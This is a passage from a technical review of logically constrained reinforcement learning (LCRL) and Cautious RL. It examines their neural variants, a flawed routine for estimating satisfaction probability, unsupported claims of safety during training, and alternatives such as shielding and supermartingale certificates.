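A table needs one row per state, so it cannot cover continuous positions or speeds. The neural versions of LCRL replace the table with neural networks that estimate values for states the agent has never visited. These versions use a separate network, or set of networks, for each automaton state. Hasanbeig and colleagues first tried a single network with the automaton state as an input, but it performed poorly. They think the network treated some dissimilar automaton states as similar.

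In neural fitted Q-iteration, the agent first collects experience and then trains the networks on it, starting with those for the accepting states and working backwards. DDPG learns while the agent acts. It trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good they are.

The main tests were these:

- **Mars rover.** A simulated rover has to reach targets and avoid dangerous ground. On two versions with five actions, neural fitted Q-iteration converged after 50 episodes and gave estimates of 0.991 and 0.992. The hardest version has continuous actions and twelve targets to visit in order, and DDPG took 17,000 episodes.
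- **Cart-pole.** A cart has to move back and forth between two regions for ever while balancing a pole. DDPG converged after 100 episodes, against 420 with a Rabin automaton.
- **Montezuma's Revenge.** In this Atari game, the agent has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull, fetch a key and return to open a door. LCRL used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action values from the game's screen. It took 400,000 episodes and more than 4,000 minutes, and the article includes a picture of the agent unlocking a door but no success rate.

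For the rover, they compared neural fitted Q-iteration with two other ways of handling continuous states. One divides the state space into cells as the agent explores, and the other estimates values from a fixed set of sample points. They report that the neural method "easily outperformed the competitors".

Montezuma's Revenge is famous because random play almost never finds the key and brings it to the door. In the thesis, Hasanbeig cites an average score of zero for the original DQN. But the DQN had only the screen and the score, while LCRL also has a human-written formula that specifies what to fetch and where to take it. The comparison shows that such hints are useful, but not that LCRL is better than the DQN at exploring without them.

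The thesis describes an earlier version of this test that uses a table with over 700,000 states and the six actions that have any effect in the first room. Hasanbeig added a small machine that tracks the rolling skull's position, and copied what the agent learned at one position to the others. This also relies on a person's understanding of the game.

Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 article that the guarantees for finite problems do not carry over to these versions. In the tool paper, they write more optimistically that the guarantees still hold, but "only asymptotically".

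In the neural versions, Hasanbeig and colleagues also add a small random positive number to the reward at every step, even when the agent makes no progress, to keep the networks from getting stuck in symmetrical solutions. Because the reward is then always positive, the 2023 discount, taken literally, applies at every step. This brings back the constant discounting that made the 2018 theorem false. The printed algorithms for both neural methods in fact use an ordinary discount factor.

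The estimates are also harder to check, because PRISM can't calculate an exact answer for a continuous problem. The article gives no estimate for the tasks with continuous actions.

### Calculating the satisfaction probability

The 2018 preprint's optional routine for calculating the satisfaction probability works only on finite problems. Besides the transition probabilities that it estimates from counts, it keeps a value $V$ for each product state. This starts at 0 if the automaton is in a sink, from which it can never accept, and at 1 otherwise. Whenever the agent visits a state $s$, the routine updates its value:

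$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} \bar{P}(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the estimated transition probability. The zeros spread backwards from the sinks, and the other values fall. Because it updates only the states that the agent visits, the routine can ignore parts of the environment that don't matter for the task.

Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the results with PRISM's on one of the large grids and on the small one, and found them identical. They state that the equation behind the update has only one solution, so the values must converge to the true probabilities. They also claimed a proof of convergence in a 2018 poster.

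But the equation has more than one solution. Setting every value to 0 always satisfies it, because the equation doesn't set the value of success to 1. The proof relies on a lemma that the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of values closer together. The inequality in the lemma only shows that they don't move further apart, so it doesn't prove that the update is a contraction.

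The routine can therefore give the wrong answer even when it knows the transition probabilities exactly. Suppose the agent is in a hall, where it can stay as long as it likes or go through a door. Behind the door it reaches the target with probability 0.6 and falls into a pit with probability 0.4. The task is to reach the target and avoid the pit, so the best possible satisfaction probability is 0.6. The update for the hall is

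$$V(\text{hall}) \leftarrow \max\{V(\text{hall}),\ 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0\}$$

The value starts at 1 and stays there, so the routine counts an agent that never leaves the hall as certain to succeed, even though it never reaches its target.

With exact transition probabilities, the values converge to the highest probability of never entering a sink. This is correct for a task such as "always avoid C". For "eventually reach A", the automaton has no sink, so the routine gives 1 everywhere, even if A cannot be reached. The preprint's formal definition of a sink would also cover states where the automaton is only waiting for an event, but then the starting state would have value 0 even when A can be reached.

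The match with PRISM on the large grid could not have revealed this problem. The robot slips at random, so it can't stay in one place for ever and eventually reaches the target or an unsafe cell whatever it does. Avoiding the sinks for ever therefore has the same probability as completing the task.

The result for the small grid is harder to explain. A robot that enters the top row is trapped, but the automaton for "eventually always at the target" stays in a waiting state, so the published rule should leave the trapped robot's value at 1. The reported match suggests that the program handled this trap in a way the preprint does not describe.

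The standard method for a known MDP avoids the problem by starting the values at 1 only in the regions where the agent can succeed for ever, and at 0 elsewhere. In the hall example, the target starts at 1 and the hall at 0, and the first update raises the hall to 0.6. The method requires knowing which transitions are possible, though the routine's counts would eventually provide that.

In the thesis, Hasanbeig repeats the routine and the statement that "the solution is unique", with no exception for an agent that can stay put. The 2023 article leaves the routine out and instead estimates the satisfaction probability by multiplying the agent's learned value for its starting state by $(1-\eta)/r_p$. This avoids the false claim, but the error from failing runs remains. At the tool's default of $\eta = 0.95$, a run that earns ten rewards and then fails counts as 40% of a success. The estimate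 also depends on Q-learning having converged.

### Checking the policy independently

When the environment is finite and known, a better test is to fix the learned policy and have a model checker calculate how likely it is to satisfy the formula. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) used PRISM this way to evaluate their method in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*. Hahn and colleagues built a model checker into Mungojerrie, their tool for reinforcement learning with the same class of goals. The LCRL paper mentions Mungojerrie as related work but does not compare LCRL with it.

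A model checker has to work through the whole problem again. With a proof certificate, the program that finds the policy also supplies evidence that a much simpler program can check. Abate has since worked on such certificates, using supermartingales, which are quantities that do not increase on average from one step to the next.

For "always avoid C", such a certificate assigns every state a number that is never negative and is at least 1 in C. If the policy never makes this number rise on average from any state outside C, the chance of ever entering C is at most the number at the starting state. For example, a starting number of 0.02 means a chance of at most 2%. The checker only has to test one inequality per state, regardless of how the policy or the numbers were found.

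Showing that the agent eventually reaches A requires the number to fall by at least some fixed amount on average at each step until the agent gets there. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves one cell towards A with probability 0.85 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The number of cells left falls by 0.85 on average, so the robot reaches A with probability 1. If the policy is to stay in the hall for ever, no such number exists, because the agent's state never changes and the number can't fall, so the check catches the mistake that the 2018 routine makes.

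In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024), Abate, Giacobbe and Roy extend these certificates to all goals that LTL can express, including in environments with infinitely many states. Their certificates show that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the checker needs a mathematical model of the environment, and LCRL is designed for users who do not have one.

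## Does Cautious RL keep the agent safe while it learns?

In its two published tests, Cautious RL made an agent fail much less often during training, but there is no proven limit on how often it can fail. The agent can estimate a risk as zero when it is not, and a limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk over a whole training run. Some later methods do guarantee safety during learning, but they need more information in advance.

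### Learning like a trainee pilot

A Q-learning agent has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. This does little harm in a simulator, but a real robot might break before it has learned anything useful. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) compares the problem with learning to fly a helicopter. A trainee pulls the lever until the helicopter just leaves the ground, lands again at once, and then hovers a little longer each time. A trained pilot's manoeuvres would be too dangerous at first but become safe with practice.

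Cautious RL adds this kind of restraint to LCRL. The agent explores only inside a safe padding, the set of state-action pairs it currently estimates to be safe enough to try. The padding grows as the agent gains experience.

The method assumes that the agent starts with a rough model $P_a$ of how its actions move it, though this model may be wrong for its environment. It also assumes that the agent can see the labels of all states within a few steps, a distance called the observation radius $r_o$. The task formula determines which states are unsafe, because a state counts as unsafe if its label would send the task's automaton to a dead end.

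### The two learners

The agent has a pessimistic learner, which estimates risks, and an optimistic one, which is the Q-learner from LCRL with the same reward. At each step, the pessimistic learner looks $H$ moves ahead. It gives every visible safe state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and then works backwards:

$$u_k(x) = \min_a \sum_{x'} P_a(x,a,x')\,u_{k+1}(x')$$

After $H$ rounds, $u_0(x)$ is the estimated chance of staying safe for $H$ moves from state $x$ if the agent picks the worst possible action every time. The estimated risk of taking action $a$ now is

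$$U_H(s,a) = 1 - \sum_{s'} P_a(s,a,s')\,u_0(s')$$

The rest of the step goes as follows:

1. The pessimistic learner removes every action whose risk is at or above the critical probability, which the user sets before training.
2. It sorts the remaining actions by risk and passes on only the safest $\kappa$ of them. On the first visit to a state, $\kappa$ is 1.
3. The optimistic learner picks the action on this list with the highest $Q(s,a) - r_p U_H(s,a)$, so risk also counts against actions that are on the list.
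4. The agent acts, updates its Q-table, and updates $P_a$ from the number of times each action has led to each state.
5. As visits to the state accumulate, $\kappa$ rises until the list includes every action below the critical probability, and the horizon $H$ shrinks from $r_o$ to 1.

Hasanbeig and colleagues shorten the horizon because an agent that knows a state well can consider riskier decisions there. But the shorter horizon leaves out dangers two moves away, which are just as real in a familiar state. Both $\kappa$ and $H$ depend on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried each action there. Since the agent can take only the top action at first, the others may still be untested when they become available. The published algorithm also has no rule for a state in which every action is too risky.

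### The tests

In the first test, a robot on a 20-by-20 grid has to cross a bridge between unsafe cells to reach its target. As in the 2018 grid tests, each action works as intended with probability 0.85, and otherwise the robot slips. In the robot's initial model, its moves always work. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate 0.85 and the observation radius 2.

Without the padding, 36.48% of 500 training episodes ended in an unsafe cell. With it, none did, and learning converged after 170 episodes instead of 500.

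The critical probability was 0.82, so the agent could take actions with an estimated risk of up to 82%. A robot that steers straight at an unsafe cell in this grid enters it at least 85% of the time, so 0.82 is just low enough to rule out that move. Hasanbeig and colleagues say they chose a value close to 0.85 "for the sake of exposition" and that users should be more conservative in an unknown environment. Choosing the value this way requires knowing how slippery the grid is, which the agent is not supposed to know.

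The absence of failures is hard to explain. The authors write that crossing the bridge has a high risk of slipping into an unsafe state, yet they report that all 500 episodes succeeded. Even if the risk were only 1% per crossing, the probability of 500 safe crossings would be 0.7%.

The printed risk formula doesn't fit the result either. Under the robot's starting model, any move to a cell beside an unsafe one has a risk of 1, because the worst next action would enter the unsafe cell. On a bridge one or two cells wide, every cell is beside an unsafe one, so the robot could never choose to cross. The authors chose an observation radius of 2 to be close to the "bridge gap", which suggests the bridge is about that wide. The program may have used a less strict rule than the printed one.

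The second test was a game of Pacman with over 80,000 states and the same ghost behaviour as in the 2018 preprint. Over 20,000 episodes, the padding reduced the failure rate from 52.69% to 10.77%, but the ghosts still caught the agent more than 2,000 times.

According to the text, the agent without the padding took 80,000 episodes to win for the first time. But the table gives that agent a success rate of 47.31% over 20,000 episodes, or about 9,500 wins. Hasanbeig repeats both figures in the thesis without comment. Someone may have confused the number of episodes with the number of states, or 80,000 may have been the time to convergence, as it was for LCRL on the small Pacman board in the 2023 article. Until someone explains the mismatch, the Pacman figures are weak evidence for how much the padding speeds up learning.

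In both tests, the cautious agent also had the labels of nearby states and a model of its own movements, while the ordinary agent had neither. The comparison shows that this information helps, but it does not show that Cautious RL makes the best use of it.

### No theorem about failures during training

In their 2020 paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues conclude that their method "ensures agent safety" during and after learning. *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop overview by Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2019), describes it as "ensuring strict safety". Elsewhere in the 2020 paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues make the weaker claim that the agent avoids violations "up to some probability level".

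The paper does not prove either version. Its only numbered theorem is a standard result that an MDP with bounded rewards and finitely many actions has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. The theoretical guarantees mentioned in the abstract are about the final policy and the convergence of learning. They rest on the optimality theorems of the earlier LCRL papers, which do not cover the agent's behaviour during learning.

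One obstacle to a safety theorem is the way the agent estimates probabilities. It divides the number of times an action has led to a given state by the number of times the agent has taken that action. The algorithm sets both counts to 2 after the first try, so the first observed outcome gets an estimated probability of 1, regardless of the starting model.

Suppose the robot stands beside an unsafe cell and moves away from it into open ground. If slips are equally likely to end in each of the four neighbouring cells and the current one, this move takes the robot into the unsafe cell 3% of the time. The chance of ten tries without a slip is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. After ten such tries, the estimated risk with a horizon of 1 is exactly zero. But ten tries are so little evidence that a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of a slip would still run from 0 to about 31%.

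The estimate can also be too high. If the first try of an action happens to end in the unsafe cell, the estimated risk is 1, and the agent never takes that action from the same cell again. It therefore never gets the data that would correct the estimate.

Even perfect estimates would not be enough, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 1% risk at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. To keep the total risk over 100 steps down to 5%, the limit per step would have to be about 0.05%. The critical probability only limits the risk of each action, so it does not bound the risk of an episode, let alone of a training run with thousands of episodes.

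### Actions that the agent never tries

The proof that Q-learning converges assumes the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but the padding permanently blocks some actions. Hasanbeig and colleagues reply that the list of allowed actions grows until it excludes only the critically unsafe ones, which an optimal policy would never take. They also point out that Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one.

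But off-policy learning still needs data on every action. The table entry for a blocked action keeps its starting value, and the Q-learning update takes the maximum over all actions, including blocked ones. If the table starts with high values, these entries inflate the values of other actions. The final policy picks the action with the highest entry regardless of risk, so it may choose one that the agent was never allowed to try. Starting the table at zero avoids this, because no reward is negative.

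An optimal policy can also include actions that Cautious RL blocks. The risk formula assumes the worst possible behaviour after each step, so it can block a step that is safe for a sensible agent. In other cases the only route to the target really is more dangerous than the user allows. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that the critical probability can change the final policy when safety and success conflict. They illustrate this with a slippery grid that has two routes to the target, and compare maps of the learned values with and without the padding, but they give no success rates.

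### Taking uncertainty into account

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, including Abate and Kroening, developed a successor that corrects several of these faults. The agent now assumes that it will take the safest actions after the current one, not the worst. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk. It also tracks how uncertain its estimates are.

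For each action, the agent has a Dirichlet distribution, which is a way of representing beliefs about a set of probabilities. It amounts to starting with some imaginary observations of each outcome and adding the real ones. From these beliefs, the agent calculates an approximate mean $\bar\varrho$ and variance $\bar V$ for the risk, and combines them with Cantelli's inequality, a general bound on how far a random quantity is likely to exceed its mean:

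$$\Phi = \bar\varrho + \sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}$$

The agent can be at least $C$ confident that the risk is no higher than $\Phi$, and it takes an action only if $\Phi$ is within the user's limit. Suppose the robot that has moved away from an unsafe cell ten times without slipping started with one imaginary observation for each of the five possible outcomes. Its expected risk of slipping into the unsafe cell is now 1/15, or about 7%, and with $C = 0.9$, $\Phi$ is about 25%. The 2020 rule would estimate the risk as zero.

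Mitta and colleagues tested this on a similar 20 by 20 grid with a bridge, where the robot slips only 4% of the time. The table gives averages over ten agents with five actions each. The "accurate" starting belief matches the true probabilities.

| Starting belief | Risk limit | Successes | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 404.3 | 54.2 | 500 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 506.0 | 417.9 | 1,500 |
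| Weakly informative | 33% | 424.3 | 32.1 | 500 |
| Weakly informative | 1% | 384.6 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Accurate | 1% | 407.4 | 14.4 | 500 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 421.3 | 1.1 | 500 |
| None (Q-learning with a penalty) | none | 414.6 | 990.5 | 1,500 |

Every setting produced some failures, even though this grid is much less slippery than the one in the 2020 test. This makes the earlier result of zero failures look even stranger.

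A stricter limit did not always help. With the uninformative belief and a limit of 1%, every action near an unsafe cell looked too dangerous, so the agent picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action looked safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one run it chose to stay in a cell and remained there until it slipped off.

The agent failed more often with the accurate belief than with the weakly informative one under the same risk limit. With the accurate belief, it correctly calculated that walking along the edge carried a 1% risk per step, which the limit allowed. That risk added up over each episode, and the agent failed in almost 3% of them. With the weakly informative belief, it estimated the risk at 6.25%, so it stayed one cell further away.

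In a Pacman test with one agent per setting, the cautious agents failed in 77 of 311 episodes when they looked two steps ahead and in 68 of 275 when they looked three steps ahead. Q-learning with a penalty lost all 1,500 games. But the cautious agents' failure rate was about 25% because training stopped once the success rate passed 75%.

The confidence bound is approximate and covers one action over a few steps, not the whole of training. The required confidence also falls towards zero as visits accumulate, until only the expected risk counts. Under the paper's convergence theorem, this expected risk approaches the true risk if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. Mitta and colleagues accept that a safe agent may be unable to explore the whole environment, so this condition may not hold.

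### Shields

The main alternative is shielding, in which a separate program stops the agent from taking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before training by solving a game between the agent and its environment. An action is safe if, after taking it, the agent can avoid violating the safety rule forever, whatever the environment does. A shielded car brakes early enough to stop before a cliff, whereas an agent with a horizon of one or two steps might detect the cliff too late to stop.

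This kind of shield guarantees safety during learning, for any learning algorithm, but the designer must supply a model that includes everything the environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse model without probabilities, so Hasanbeig and colleagues' objection that the agent has to observe the entire MDP is overstated for this kind of shield. The shield also allows no risk. On the slippery grid, it would always keep the robot off a narrow bridge, since any step there might end in an unsafe cell.

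In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues allow some risk. They use a model checker to calculate how dangerous each action is, which requires the transition probabilities for the part of the environment that matters for safety. If these probabilities are correct, the shield avoids the estimation errors of Cautious RL. But it still evaluates one action at a time, so it doesn't limit the total risk.

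Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this problem has no perfect solution. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly one, and the user accepts a 50% chance of death. A policy that takes the deadly door only in the first room is acceptable, and so is one that takes it only in the second. A shield that allows both policies must allow the deadly door in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that always dies. Every safe shield must therefore block some acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues construct shields that limit the total risk by taking the agent's history into account, but these need a model with probabilities.

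### Guarantees without known probabilities

Two other papers from 2026 deal with unknown probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies the case closest to the trainee pilot's. The agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It estimates a range for each probability while it trains and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

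The first shields are so cautious that they can stop the agent from finding out which actions are safe, so in 5% of steps the agent ignores the shield and picks any action at random. This rules out a strict safety guarantee during training. In most of the five test environments, the agent still had about as many failures in training as one with a shield based on the true probabilities. In a test with a gravity well, 3.9% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, compared with 99.2% without a shield. In an aircraft test, 8.3% were unsafe, which is above the shield's nominal limit of 5%.

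They also measured the effect of the shield's horizon, the number of steps it checks ahead. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with some risk at each step, then follows it for 100 steps. Shields with horizons of up to 75 steps let the agent take the risky road, and the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100, the final policy never failed. The Cautious RL grid test used a horizon of at most two steps.

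In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, again including Abate, give the strongest guarantee for an unknown environment. They first sample every action in every state many times and calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability. They then build the shield for the worst probabilities within these intervals.

The shield limits the total risk by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run. Suppose 10% is left and an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. The agent may then assign a budget of 20% to the first room and 0% to the second, provided it can be completely safe in the second, because the average is still 10%. If the interval allows a probability of up to 0.6 for the first room, the worst-case average is 12%, and the shield rejects the plan. The authors prove that, if the true probabilities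 lie within the intervals, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the total risk of a run within the user's limit, both during learning and afterwards. In their experiments, they set the confidence that the intervals contain the true probabilities at 95%.

They also tested shields based on simple estimates from counts, the kind that Cautious RL uses. With small or moderate numbers of samples, these shields often fell short of the required level of safety, while the new shields met it. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the experiments.

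The guarantee applies only after the samples have been collected, and the method cannot build a shield if there are too few. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took up to 20,000 samples of each action in each state from a simulator, where mistakes do no damage. A user with neither a simulator nor enough past data would have to collect the samples on the real system, with no shield to prevent accidents.
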